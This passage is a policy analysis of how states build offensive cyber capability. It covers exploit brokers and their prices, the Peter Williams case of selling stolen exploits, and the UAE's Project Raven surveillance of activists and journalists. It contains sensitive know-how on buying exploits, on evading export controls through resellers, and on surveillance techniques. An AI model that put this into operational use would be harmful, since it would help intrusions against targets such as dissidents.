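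Test ranges stay with the agency because they are physical facilities. Smeets reports that military organisations generally still prefer purpose-built ranges to commercial ones that run on rented cloud computers, because they need to imitate particular targets. For ordinary products, a new employer can build an adequate range fairly cheaply. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* describes how Israel could buy the exact camera models used in Iran and hire researchers to take them apart. Matt Brown, a security researcher interviewed for the article, gets devices for his own work from eBay and electronic waste. But testers can't learn from a copy of the product how the target has set it up or what else runs beside it. The agency learns that from its interception and its agents, so a range is less useful without them.

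Human agents are the hardest part of a cyber capability for former staff to take with them. According to Smeets, a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic collected information that helped the United States and Israel update and install Stuxnet, the malware they used to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges. An operator who used such information might never learn who supplied it. Even if she did, the agent would have little reason to take the same risks for a foreign company that could not protect him or his family.

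### Access prepared over years

An agency that has already paid for its tools and infrastructure can carry out the next operation cheaply. RAND (2024), in a report on protecting AI models from theft, points out that outsiders often judge whether an attack is feasible by its full cost, including tool development. For a state with existing infrastructure, one more attack costs much less.

Suppose that an agency spends $20 million over several years getting into a country's phone network, and that following one more person through it then costs $100,000. The first target costs $20.1 million and the second $100,000. After a hundred targets, the average is $300,000. If an operator from that agency joins a firm with no access to the network, the firm faces the $20.1 million again, however good she is. She may bring the first cost down by avoiding mistakes, but she can't bring it down to $100,000.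 (The amounts are invented, and a real agency would also have to keep paying to maintain its access as the target replaced equipment.)

An agency that already has such access can use it at short notice, as a recent strike in Iran shows. On 28 February 2026 an air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his compound in Tehran. The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times article, reports that Israel had for years had access to nearly all of the city's traffic cameras. One camera showed where the bodyguards of senior officials parked their cars. To learn whom each guard usually protected, Israel combined such footage with the guards' addresses, working hours and routes. It had also penetrated the mobile phone networks, and it disrupted parts of about a dozen phone towers near the compound so that callers trying to warn the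 guards would find their phones busy. The attackers had planned for months, but they adjusted the operation when they learned that Khamenei would meet senior officials that Saturday morning, which was too late to build that access from scratch.

Much of this comes from anonymous officials, who had an interest in making Israeli intelligence look all-seeing. Hacking was only one source. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, worked alongside military intelligence analysts and agents recruited by Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. The CIA had a human source whose information about the meeting was more concrete than anything from the cameras or phones. Sima Shine, a former Mossad official, traced the success partly to a 2001 order to make Iran Mossad's priority.

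Hacking the cameras may not have been the hardest part. Iran hacked cameras in Jerusalem during the June 2025 war to see what damage its missiles had done. Brown told Scientific American that getting into a closed government network is hard, but the cameras inside often don't need a password. A small team of veterans might therefore manage to watch a street in Tehran, but it would lack the years of earlier observations from which Israel knew which parked car mattered.

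In the war that followed the strike on Khamenei, Iran had experienced operators and a strong reason to retaliate, but its cyber operations had little visible effect at first. Aybars Tuncdogan of King's College London, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that restraint may explain why Iran avoided spectacular attacks on the United States, but not why it did so little to Israel, which it was already attacking with missiles. He thinks the main reason was that Iran lacked access prepared before the war, so its operators had to start breaking in when defenders were already expecting them. Bombing may also have disrupted their work, and an outsider can't easily separate the two causes. But Iranian activity grew as the war went on, which fits his explanation and would be odd if the operators had simply lacked skill.

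### The scale of the American effort

Public figures on the size of the American effort cover different things, and few isolate offensive work. The oldest comes from a secret budget that Snowden leaked to the Washington Post. *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013), the Post's article as published in the Japan Times, reports that US intelligence services conducted 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. A separate $652 million project, code-named GENIE, placed implants on tens of thousands of foreign machines a year. According to Business Recorder, the project had just over 21,200 implants in 2008 and was projected to control at least 85,000 by the end of 2013.

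More recent figures are much larger, mainly because they include defence. RAND found that the Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and another $2.6 billion for training. For 2025 the department requested $14.5 billion for all its cyberspace activities, including cybersecurity and research, according to GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025). GAO counted 60,763 military and civilian staff and 9,501 contractors in organisations that conducted cyberspace operations at the end of 2024. Of these, 14,542 staff and 6,285 contractors belonged to organisations aligned with Cyber Command. Many of them run or defend the military's own networks.

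Cyber Command carried out over 6,000 successful operations in 2024 (Defense Daily, *Cyber Command Increasing Operations, Acting Commander Says*) and over 8,000 missions in 2025 (Nextgov, *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says*, 2026). The command also defends networks and supports other forces, so these totals don't show that offensive work has grown more than thirtyfold since 2011. Its commander, who also directs the NSA, controls nearly $4 billion of the defence budget. He nonetheless told the Senate in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that his force was too small for the threats it faced, though commanders tend to say this when asking for money. Still, a client who hires twenty former American operators gets people who are used to having thousands of others to call on.

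### What a state client has of its own

A government that hires veterans is better placed than a private team because it has its own police, telecom companies and diplomats. Inside its borders, these make up for most of what the veterans left behind. The government can order a telecom company to hand over records or install interception equipment, and its police can seize a phone or question a network administrator. The veterans may have to hack only what those powers don't reach, such as encrypted messages on a phone that the police can't seize without alerting its owner. RAND warns that organisations find it significantly harder to protect themselves in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. Some governments can also compel technology companies to help, as Tuncdogan notes, although a mid-tier state that imports most of its technology has fewer makers to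 compel.

The same powers are much weaker abroad. Belgium owned most of Belgacom, and its federal police, domestic secret service and military intelligence all worked on the case, but outside Belgium they depended on foreign companies and police forces to answer their questions. They could ask openly because they were investigating a crime, whereas a government that wants to spy on a foreign telecom company can't ask it which computers its engineers use.

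| What the veterans left behind | What a state client can use at home | What it still lacks abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Signals access | Orders to its own telecom companies | Traffic that never crosses its territory |
| Databases of networks and engineers | Company records and staff lists | Years of mapping in each target country |
| Hidden infrastructure | Little need for it, since it can act through the police | A stock of servers and identities that nobody can trace to it |
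| Test ranges | The equipment its own companies use | Knowledge of how the target has set up its equipment |
| Vulnerability pipeline | Less need for exploits where the police can seize a device | A steady supply for well-defended targets |
| Human agents and physical access | Police searches and cooperative employees | Recruited insiders and ways to reach equipment |
| Partner agencies | Little need for them | Partners with access it doesn't have |
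| Legal authority and protection | Permission under its own law | Permission under the law of the target's country or the veterans' home country |
| Analysts and linguists | Native speakers who know the country | Specialists in each target country |

The boundary between home and abroad is less clear for communications. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government require American companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners outside the country. Rudd called this one of Cyber Command's primary sources of intelligence on cyber threats. It produces so much because people all over the world use American services. A mid-tier state has a smaller version of this advantage, since it can collect from visitors' phones, from calls between exiles and their families, and from any international cables that cross its territory. Veterans working for it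 might therefore do well against a dissident abroad who calls home every week, but much worse against a foreign ministry whose staff have no contact with the country.

Diplomats can help fill the gap by negotiating intelligence agreements, and an embassy gives a few officers a base from which to recruit agents. But foreign services choose what they share and usually want something in return. When Canada's agency helped GCHQ improve its search tool, both agencies were already working on similar tools, and their alliance held regular conferences on the subject. A new cyber service may have money or a useful location to offer, but it will probably have little intelligence to trade at first. Its partners may also hesitate to share their best methods with a service that relies on foreign contractors who could leave for another employer.

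## Which missing parts can money buy?

A mid-tier state that has hired veterans still needs exploits for targets abroad, servers that nobody can trace to it, and a way to train more people, all of which it can buy. It can also pay firms for access to a target's phone or computer, so its own staff don't need to know how to break in.

Strong states also buy exploits. In *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, Uren (2025) explains that even American agencies find it hard to share them. The NSA needs access to some targets for decades and doesn't want another agency to expose a good exploit for short-term gain. The FBI may have to defend its methods in court. Many other agencies need exploits but are too small to develop them, and a mid-tier state is in much the same position.

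### Developers, brokers and resellers

Security experts told DeSombre Bernsen that thousands of people worldwide can probably find zero-days and write exploits for them, but that only a few hundred could be trained to do it well. Many work alone or in small firms. They struggle to find a government buyer unless they have hired someone who recently left that government, so they often sell to a broker.

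According to the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, which draws on interviews with people in the trade, a broker usually sells a single exploit or component to a government or another broker. A reseller acquires the rights to a whole product, such as a spyware package, and may add technical support, training and changes to suit local conditions. Some resellers also lease out domains and private network connections. Resellers of the Predator spyware have set up training centres and supplied data-analysis systems. A client can therefore buy something from each of the Atlantic Council's five pillars, although the quality varies.

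### What exploits cost

Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, publishes the prices it offers developers. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* reproduces the list as it stood in April 2026. A "zero-click" exploit works without any action by the target, and a "one-click" exploit needs the target to open a link.

| Target | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $5 million to $7 million |
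| Android phone, zero-click chain | $5 million |
| Chrome browser on a phone, one-click chain | $2 million to $3 million |
| Chrome browser on a desktop computer, full chain | $1.5 million |
| Windows computer, zero-click chain | $1 million |
| Microsoft Exchange mail server | $250,000 |
| Cisco, Fortinet or Citrix network device | $100,000 |
| D-Link, TP-Link or Netgear router | $50,000 |

In 2019, Crowdfense offered at most $3 million for a phone exploit chain, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. In 2023, SecurityWeek reported that Crowdfense's Russian competitor Operation Zero had raised its top offer for phone exploit chains from $200,000 to $20 million and said the end user was "a non-NATO country".

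These lists are also advertisements. A huge offer brings a broker publicity even if nobody sells it a qualifying exploit, and the lists don't show what customers pay after the broker adds its margin. Court records from the Williams case, described below, give some prices that were actually agreed. Operation Zero agreed to pay one seller about $240,000 for an exploit in 2022, $2 million for another in December 2023 and $500,000 for a third in June 2025. The $2 million matched an offer the broker had advertised three months earlier, so at least some advertised prices are genuine.

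The cheaper exploits on the list matter most for the gas operation. Crowdfense pays about $100,000 for an exploit for the kind of gateway the ministry uses, and almost any government could afford several times that. TrendAI argues that such exploits are underpriced for the access they give. It has a reason to stress the danger, because it sells security products and runs a programme that buys flaws to get them fixed, but attackers' behaviour supports its argument. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) found that just over half of the zero-day exploitation they attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 targeted security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network. Most such devices can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders.

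An exploit for the gateway gets the operator only as far as the gateway. She then has to find her way to the officials' documents without setting off an alarm. So a client that has hired good operators but no developers can get a lot out of a $100,000 exploit, while one that has no operators may get nothing.

### Access as a service

A client without operators can pay a firm for access instead. The firm combines exploits, malware and servers in one product and, according to DeSombre Bernsen, guarantees to keep it working for an agreed period. NSO Group, which was worth about $1 billion at its peak, sells Pegasus this way.

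Charrier and colleagues at Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 before a fix was available. For the first time since Google began keeping count, they attributed more of these to commercial surveillance vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Google could say who was behind 42 of the 90, and commercial vendors had definitely or probably used 18 of those, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* reports that Google firmly attributed 15 to vendors and 12 to state espionage groups.

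That lead is narrow, and Google could not attribute more than half of the total. It can also count only detected zero-days, and the best state operators are probably the hardest to detect. The vendors' share may also be inflated because they concentrate on phones and browsers, and several of the phone chains that researchers found in 2025 used three or more flaws, each of which counts separately. The figures do show that a government can get working zero-days without employing anyone who could find one, though they don't show that vendors are now better than states.

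Money buys a narrow range of exploits. Buyers mostly want to get into iPhones and Android phones, so brokers and resellers concentrate on those, and people in the trade told the Atlantic Council that there was little money for less obvious flaws. A client who wants to read a dissident's messages will therefore find much more on offer than one who wants documents from a ministry's internal network.

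The client also learns little from using the product. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus point out that such a "black box" may not show how it breaks into the target, and that it limits which operations are technically possible. The client's staff cannot rebuild the product if the vendor stops supplying it, which can happen for reasons unrelated to the client. For example, after WhatsApp sued NSO Group in 2019, NSO eventually had to stop exploiting WhatsApp and pay a large sum.

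### Why buyers can't be sure what they have bought

DeSombre Bernsen studied how the United States and China get their exploits. Between June 2024 and March 2025 she reviewed the literature, analysed data from a website that tracks hacking competitions, and interviewed about thirty people, including founders of exploit firms, procurement officials, and current and former intelligence officials from the Five Eyes countries. She concluded that zero-days were becoming harder to exploit and more expensive, and that middlemen raised prices further and eroded trust. She also concluded that governments could "almost never be sure" that a capability was theirs alone.

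Her findings about prices and trust rest mainly on the interviews, many of them anonymous. She discloses that she knew many of the interviewees from the industry and that one was her husband, who ran a US government research programme on exploit chains. People who sell exploits also have a reason to complain about middlemen and cautious customers. But there is other evidence of rising difficulty, since Charrier and colleagues found that phone makers' improved protections had forced some attackers to chain more flaws together.

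A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who doesn't know the market might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and that the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million. People in the trade told the Atlantic Council that brokers add only 10% to 15% each time they resell an exploit. At 15%, an exploit would have to be resold an implausible fifteen or so times for its price to rise from $100,000 to $750,000. More likely, a few middlemen take far more than 15% when the seller doesn't know the market or the buyer is desperate. Some of the increase may also pay for real work, such as testing. Whole products can also carry large markups, such as the nearly $1.5 million a reseller added when it sold Pegasus to Poland's anti-corruption agency.

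A buyer can lose exclusive use of an exploit if a broker sells it to several customers or if two researchers find the same flaw independently. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said independent discovery was happening more often because so much of the world uses products from a handful of companies. When someone else turns out to have the exploit, the buyer has only the seller's word for how that happened. In either case, the exploit is used in more operations, any of which could expose it, and defenders may blame one customer for another's attack.

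### What a veteran adds as a buyer

If a broker offers her employer an exploit for the ministry's gateway, a veteran knows what to ask about its reliability and can test it on a copy of the device. Some government buyers ask an outside firm to test exploits, and sellers worry that the firm is a competitor that will steal their work. A seller may therefore prefer a customer that can test the exploit in its own laboratory.

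The buyer also has to decide how much to tell the seller. Vendors told DeSombre Bernsen that some government customers refused to say what they wanted, so the vendors spent months on exploits that nobody intended to buy. Other customers had bought a firm's whole catalogue to hide the one item they needed, but most can no longer afford to. A former operator can often describe a need clearly enough to help the seller without revealing the target.

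A client may save the most by being able to build working tools from single exploits. DeSombre Bernsen found that some agencies could do this, while others lacked the staff and had to buy complete products. A few good developers could give a client that ability. On Crowdfense's list, an exploit that only raises an intruder's privileges on a Windows computer costs $100,000, while a full Chrome chain for desktop computers, which normally includes such an exploit, costs $1.5 million. The client wouldn't save the whole difference, because the chain's other parts are harder to find. But if a software maker fixes one of the flaws the chain uses, a client with developers may be able to replace that part and keep the rest.

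Even US Cyber Command lacks qualified procurement staff, and DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus warn that this could lead it to buy more expensive products that fit its missions poorly. A client that buys through officials who have never run an operation is likely to do worse.

A veteran can give only limited help with buying exploits. As products have become more complex, researchers have specialised, so a developer who spent ten years on phones may be a poor judge of an exploit for a mail server. Her contacts may not help either, because the best firms sell only to approved governments. Trenchant, for example, supplies only the United States and its allies, so a former American operator who works for a Gulf client may know whom to call there and still be turned away. Sellers are also suspicious of strangers, because foreign intelligence officers have approached researchers at conferences while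 pretending to work for Five Eyes governments.

### Why one purchase is not a pipeline

The best-known data on how long exploits last are old. They come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study of more than 200 zero-day exploits by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart. The flaw behind an exploit stayed publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years after its discovery, much longer than Healey's assumed half-life of one year would suggest. But about a quarter lasted no more than eighteen months, and the buyer had no good way to predict which ones. After finding a flaw, the developers took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit.

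Both figures look optimistic now. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said that exploits took days or weeks to develop in the early 2000s and six to eighteen months or more in early 2025. Their estimate also includes finding the flaw, so it isn't directly comparable with the 22 days. An exploit can also stop working long before anyone else discovers the flaw, because an unrelated update changes the code around it. A veteran developer told DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus's roundtable that one Apple update often forces the whole trade to rework its products.

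AI may be reversing part of this trend. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the security firm XBOW chained three flaws in six days. Google has since fixed all three, so faster discovery can also shorten an exploit's life.

Suppose that a client wants continuous access to Android phones for five years, and that each chain costs $5 million and works for one year. It needs five chains, which cost $25 million, and it has to have the next one ready on the day the last one fails. If it tries to build the chains itself and each takes a team eighteen months, one team will leave it without access for a third of the time. It needs at least two teams, who need salaries even in a year when they find nothing. (The one-year life is an assumption, and a lucky client might do much better.)

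Many contracts pay for continuing work as well as code. Some customers pay a flat yearly fee for everything a firm finds. US Cyber Command's budget for "cyber weapon payloads" was about $161 million in the 2025 financial year. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus found that much of the command's spending in this area went on service contracts, which pay engineers to keep improving tools. A wealthy client could match that sum but would find it harder to get the engineers, because most vulnerability researchers leave the profession within a decade and new graduates need a year or more of training before they can produce anything a firm could sell.

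A client can also lose an exploit in the middle of an operation. In 2020 and 2021, Google researchers ended several Western counter-terrorism operations by exposing the flaws in Android and Chrome that those operations were using. Western agencies could turn to other exploits, but a client that had spent its whole budget on one exploit chain would have had to wait until it could buy another.

### The Peter Williams case

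Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, a signals intelligence agency, from about 2007 until the mid-2010s. He then joined one of the two firms that became Trenchant, an exploit development subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris. He became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024, by which time he had been selling its products to Operation Zero for more than two years.

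Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes how Williams stole the code. Trenchant kept it on a network that was not connected to the internet. Williams copied files from that network in Sydney and Washington to a portable hard drive, moved them to his own computer, removed anything that identified him or the company, and sent them to the Russian broker. He called himself John Taylor, and it is unclear whether the broker knew who he was. When Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had part of one of its products, it put Williams in charge of the internal investigation. He signed his last known contract in June 2025, while the FBI was already investigating the theft.

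In February 2026 a federal court in Washington sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. He had pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets and admitted taking at least eight exploits or exploit components. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* reports that he earned $1.3 million, while the Justice Department put his employer's loss at $35 million. The loss figure is uncertain because Williams had estimated that just two of the tools accounted for about $35 million, and his lawyer objected that the defense had too little chance to question the company's claims about its losses.

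Williams is a veteran, but the exploits belonged to the contractor he joined after leaving his agency, and most of what he sold was files. Operation Zero did not need to hire him, bring him to Russia or learn from him how to run a firm like Trenchant. It could copy the files and resell them at almost no cost. The US Treasury found that Operation Zero had resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user, and Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold. This fits DeSombre Bernsen's warning about exclusivity. Trenchant's government customers may have unknowingly relied for more than two years on tools that other people also had.

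But Williams sold some skill too. Under his contracts, he would receive further payments if the exploits kept working, and in one case he agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. The code that reached South Korea suggests he may have written some of the tools himself, in which case he was well placed to repair them. Operation Zero lost that help when the FBI caught him. It could still use the files until the manufacturers fixed the flaws, but its own developers would have to keep the exploits working.

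If Williams had taken a job with the broker and brought no files, he might have supplied fewer exploits in the first year than he did by stealing them. But over several years he could have recruited developers, set up testing and taught the staff which projects to abandon. This might have enabled the broker to make more exploits itself.

### What export controls reach

Export controls apply more easily to products than to people. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a spyware firm may need a licence to export its control software, but the agreement's list does not cover a retired planner explaining to a foreign ministry how to organise a hacking unit. National laws can be stricter, and she is still bound by secrecy obligations, but neither covers everything useful she knows.

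Firms also use resellers to get around controls on products. The Atlantic Council reports that the spyware vendor QuaDream set up its own reseller in 2017 to avoid the European Union's rules on dual-use exports. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel but bought Israeli-made surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. Each extra company makes it harder for officials to see who made a product and who will use it.

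Governments can also punish the buyers. On the day Williams was sentenced, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner and several associates, including a company in the United Arab Emirates that it said the owner controlled. The sanctions were the Treasury's first under a law against the theft of trade secrets. Selling stolen files leaves evidence for such a case, including contracts and payments for each item. It would be much harder to prove what a consultant had taught in a classroom abroad.

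### What is not for sale

A client with enough money can buy exploits, servers, training and sometimes access to a particular phone. No seller on this market can supply the following:

- **Certainty that nobody else has an exploit.** A contract can promise exclusivity, but the seller can't know what other researchers have found.
- **Past traffic from a chosen target's network.** GCHQ already had this when it looked for Belgacom's engineers.
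- **The trust of a partner agency.** Partners still choose what they share.
- **Protection from other countries' courts.** A vendor can at most hide its customer's name.
- **Experience of working together against the client's own targets.** A client can hire a whole team, but the team has to learn those targets after it arrives.

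## What did the United Arab Emirates gain by hiring American operators?

From about 2009, the United Arab Emirates employed a whole team of American veterans to work for its intelligence services in Abu Dhabi, first through an American contractor and then through an Emirati company. The programme, known as Project Raven, is unusually well documented because several of the veterans later talked to reporters and three settled criminal charges with the US Justice Department. Whistleblowers and prosecutors both had reason to focus on the team's wrongdoing, so there is much better evidence about whom it spied on than about how capable it was.

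### From an American contractor to an Emirati company

According to DeSombre and colleagues, the Emirates had only limited offensive capability until 2008. That year Richard Clarke, a former US counter-terrorism coordinator, helped to create the country's first cyber surveillance agency through his consulting firm. CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, then received a contract to help develop and run the country's cyber programmes while the government set up its own version of the NSA, the National Electronic Security Authority. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) follows a Reuters investigation in dating the contract to 2009, while DeSombre and colleagues give 2010.

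American arms export rules count this kind of help as a "defense service", so CyberPoint needed a licence from the State Department. Accounts differ on how much the licence allowed. Van Grack and Folio, both former Justice Department lawyers, again rely on Reuters and write that it covered collecting information from communications systems inside and outside the Emirates, as long as CyberPoint did not target Americans. David Evenden, a former NSA operator who joined the team in 2014, said in Zero Day's *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program* that the licence covered only defensive work. But staff could not keep a copy of the licence or spend long reading it, so he may have known only what his managers told him.

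Either way, the Americans were not free to teach everything they knew. CyberPoint needed a US agency's approval before releasing information about breaking into networks, as the Justice Department explained in a statement reprinted in HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68M Hacking*.

A recruiter contacted Evenden in June 2014, and by August he and his wife were on their way to Abu Dhabi. He believed he would be protecting Emirati networks. It struck him only later that the interviewer had asked how he would break into large corporate Windows networks, which terrorist groups don't have. The team had about 35 Americans by the time he left in January 2016. CyberPoint's chief executive has long insisted that his employees did only defensive work and that anything else was rogue activity. Nine former team members told Reuters that new recruits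 were told in a second briefing that the real purpose was offensive.

In late 2015 the Emirates moved the project to DarkMatter, a company founded by an Emirati, Faisal al-Bannai. Evenden thinks the government wanted a more compliant contractor, because the Americans had begun to question some of their targets. The government may also have wanted to get around export controls on Western vendors. DeSombre and colleagues report, based on interviews with Emirati officials, that this was a motive for using a domestic company staffed with foreign talent.

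DarkMatter paid some analysts more than $200,000 and managers close to $500,000. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke joined it as senior managers in January 2016. More than half a dozen of their colleagues went home instead. CyberPoint had repeatedly warned its staff that Americans could not lawfully do this work for DarkMatter without a new licence, but neither the three men nor DarkMatter obtained one.

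### How the Americans and Emiratis divided the work

The Emirati government supplied the list of targets. The Americans looked for weaknesses in each target's systems, wrote or bought the software to exploit them, and helped monitor the results. In principle, Emirati operatives carried out the intrusion itself, but Evenden recalls that the Americans sometimes assisted and sometimes acted on their own. Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI* also describes Adams and Gericke as operators.

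This arrangement gave Emirati staff a good chance to pick up tacit knowledge, and some evidence suggests they did. After the move to DarkMatter, Emiratis ran operations against US citizens that the company's American employees did not know about, so by then they could run at least some operations without help, though probably still with tools the Americans had written or bought. These operations came at least six years after CyberPoint arrived, about twice as long as the slowest American trainees take to certify, but the Emiratis may have been ready earlier and had no reason to act alone.

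Emirati requests reached the team through Baier and Adams, and only those two knew who was asking. Evenden says Adams was good at rewording a request so that it seemed to fit the team's mission. This kept the Americans working, but it also meant that analysts often didn't know what the information was for and so couldn't suggest a better way to get it.

Evenden and his colleagues first used public sources to follow members of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda across borders. Then the Emiratis asked whether Qatar was sending money to terrorists. After the team found that it could get into the networks of many Qatari ministries, the Emiratis also asked it to track the Qatari royal family's flights and find out whether Qatar had bribed football officials to win the right to host the 2022 World Cup. The emails the team intercepted included some between a Qatari sheikha and Michelle Obama, then the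 US First Lady, about a planned visit.

Of the real operations in this section, the Qatari one most resembles the invented gas operation. It is also the best evidence that the Americans gave the Emirates something new, because Emirati police powers are no help inside a Qatari ministry. But the details come largely from one participant, and there is no public information on how well the ministries defended their networks in 2015.

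Under DarkMatter the programme spied on the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor, the British journalist Rori Donaghy and three American journalists. *Ex-U.S. intel operatives admit hacking American networks for UAE* (Schectman and Bing, 2021) adds a BBC television host and a Yemeni human rights activist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize. Emirati security forces later tortured some of the activists the team had spied on. Former DarkMatter employees also said that whenever a news report mentioned the company, a special team listed people connected with the report as future targets. A person with an ordinary phone is usually an easier target than a ministry, so the longer list of victims is not evidence that the hacking team was getting better.

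### Karma

Karma, the team's best-known tool, broke into iPhones without any action by their owners. According to the Justice Department, which described the system only in outline, it reached a target's device through the phone maker's servers. Staff used it to collect passwords and authentication tokens, the codes that online services use to recognise someone who has already logged in. They then logged in to the target's email, cloud storage and social media accounts and copied what they found. Schectman and Bing report that Project Raven used Karma against thousands of targets.

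Reports differ on whether the team built Karma or bought it. The Justice Department said that DarkMatter staff "created" two similar systems, Karma and Karma 2, over 18 months. A Reuters report carried by Fox Business says that the tool came from two unnamed American companies. Both accounts fit Van Grack and Folio's reading of the charges, in which the three men arranged for DarkMatter to buy zero-click exploits from two American companies, helped it design the programs that deployed them, and supervised their use.

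It is less certain that both exploits were American. CyberScoop's *Former US intelligence operatives charged with helping UAE hack rivals, Americans* mentions an American seller for only one of them. According to *3 Former US Officials Charged in UAE Hacking Scheme*, an Associated Press report published by SecurityWeek, Baier bought one from an American company in 2016, and the team also bought exploits in other countries.

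The Americans thus contributed to Karma mostly as experienced buyers and managers who knew what to buy and could turn it into a working system. Their contacts may have helped too, although prosecutors did not name the sellers. In 2016 at least one American company was willing to sell a zero-click phone exploit to a manager at DarkMatter.

In September 2016 Apple updated the iPhone's operating system, which made Karma much less useful. (The Justice Department did not name the company, but the phones were iPhones.) The team then created Karma 2, which used a different exploit. In the summer of 2017 the FBI told Apple about the flaw behind it, and an update that August limited Karma 2 as well. Both versions still worked on phones without the updates.

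These dates roughly show how long each exploit lasted. If DarkMatter started using Karma as soon as the three men arrived, it had about eight months before the first update. Karma 2 worked for at most eleven months, so the one-year life assumed in the Android example was slightly too long for this case. But after the first update, DarkMatter had people who could find a replacement exploit and make it work. There is no public account of a third version, although the conduct described in the charges continued until November 2019.

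The FBI's warning to Apple also suggests a drawback of hiring Americans, which is that the United States could investigate them and so more easily find the Emirates' tools. The bureau had started questioning returning CyberPoint staff in early 2016, more than a year before it alerted Apple. How it learned of the flaw is not public, but its own investigation is the most likely source.

### The 2021 settlement

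In September 2021 Baier, Adams and Gericke accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charges after three years if the defendants keep to its terms. Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000. All three also had to cooperate with the FBI, cut any ties with Emirati intelligence and police agencies, and never again seek a US security clearance. They did not dispute the facts prosecutors alleged, so those facts are the firmest evidence about the programme. In 2018 DarkMatter's founder had denied to the Associated Press that his company did any hacking.

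Baier's payment was about a year and a half of a top manager's salary at DarkMatter, and the charges covered nearly four years of work. Peter Williams, who sold stolen exploits, got more than seven years in prison. Van Grack and Folio attribute the leniency to the project's history. The defendants could have argued that they were only continuing what they had done at CyberPoint, where they believed a licence covered it. Prosecutors would also have struggled to prove that these three knew the work was illegal, or to explain why only they faced charges, because so many other Americans had done similar work. Van Grack and Folio expect prosecutors to be harsher next time because this case has warned everyone else.

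This was the first time the department had charged hacking as a breach of the arms export rules, and one of its officials cited the case as an example of policing the transfer of "human knowledge". American controls can therefore apply to people as well as products. But the export charge was for helping with a particular hacking system that counted as a military article. Prosecutors have not yet shown that they could win a case against a veteran who only taught.

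The export charge covered the unlicensed help itself. Evenden overlooked it when he complained that prosecutors had charged the men only with attacking American infrastructure, which he thought left Americans free to hack other countries from abroad. The computer fraud charge did depend on the use of computers and accounts protected by American law, so a team that avoided these would be harder to prosecute.

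### What came with the Americans and what did not

The table sorts the parts of the Emirati capability by origin. "Admitted" means the three defendants did not dispute the claim, "reported" means former staff or researchers made it, and "inferred" means it follows from other facts.

| Component | Where it came from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced operators and analysts | The Americans; DarkMatter also recruited from Israeli intelligence | Reported |
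| Operatives who carried out intrusions | The Emirati state, with the Americans training and helping them | Reported |
| Exploits | Bought, partly from American companies | Admitted |
| Exploits found in-house | DarkMatter's own researchers | Reported, with no public count |
| The software around Karma's exploits | DarkMatter staff under American managers | Admitted |
| Untraceable servers | The project's infrastructure department, which used false identities and Bitcoin | Reported |
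| Choice of targets | The Emirati government | Reported |
| Physical access to foreign visitors | The Emirati state | Reported by one participant |
| Interception inside the country | The Emirati state | Inferred |
| Legal permission | A US licence until the end of 2015; afterwards only the Emirates' own authority | Licence admitted, Emirati authority inferred |

As far as the charges show, the three Americans took no NSA exploits or documents to Abu Dhabi. The FBI investigated whether DarkMatter employees had passed on classified surveillance techniques, but the 2021 charges concerned export rules, computer fraud and the misuse of login details. Even though their team had moved together to a new employer, the three tried to keep using CyberPoint's export-controlled material and sought some of it from former colleagues who still worked at CyberPoint.

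Some of the work needed both the Emirati government's access to foreign leaders and the technical skill of the Americans, or people like them. Evenden's team regularly bought new laptops, installed malware on them and repackaged them. The sheikhs' staff then gave them to visiting foreign leaders as presents. Some of the laptops connected to the team's servers after their new owners turned them on, but some of those then sent nothing more.

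DarkMatter also applied to become a certificate authority, one of the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites and software. This status could have let it make its own malicious sites and programs look legitimate. Mozilla and Google refused to trust DarkMatter after the press exposed Project Raven.

Nor is there any sign that the Americans brought partner agencies or years of stored foreign traffic.

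### What remained afterwards

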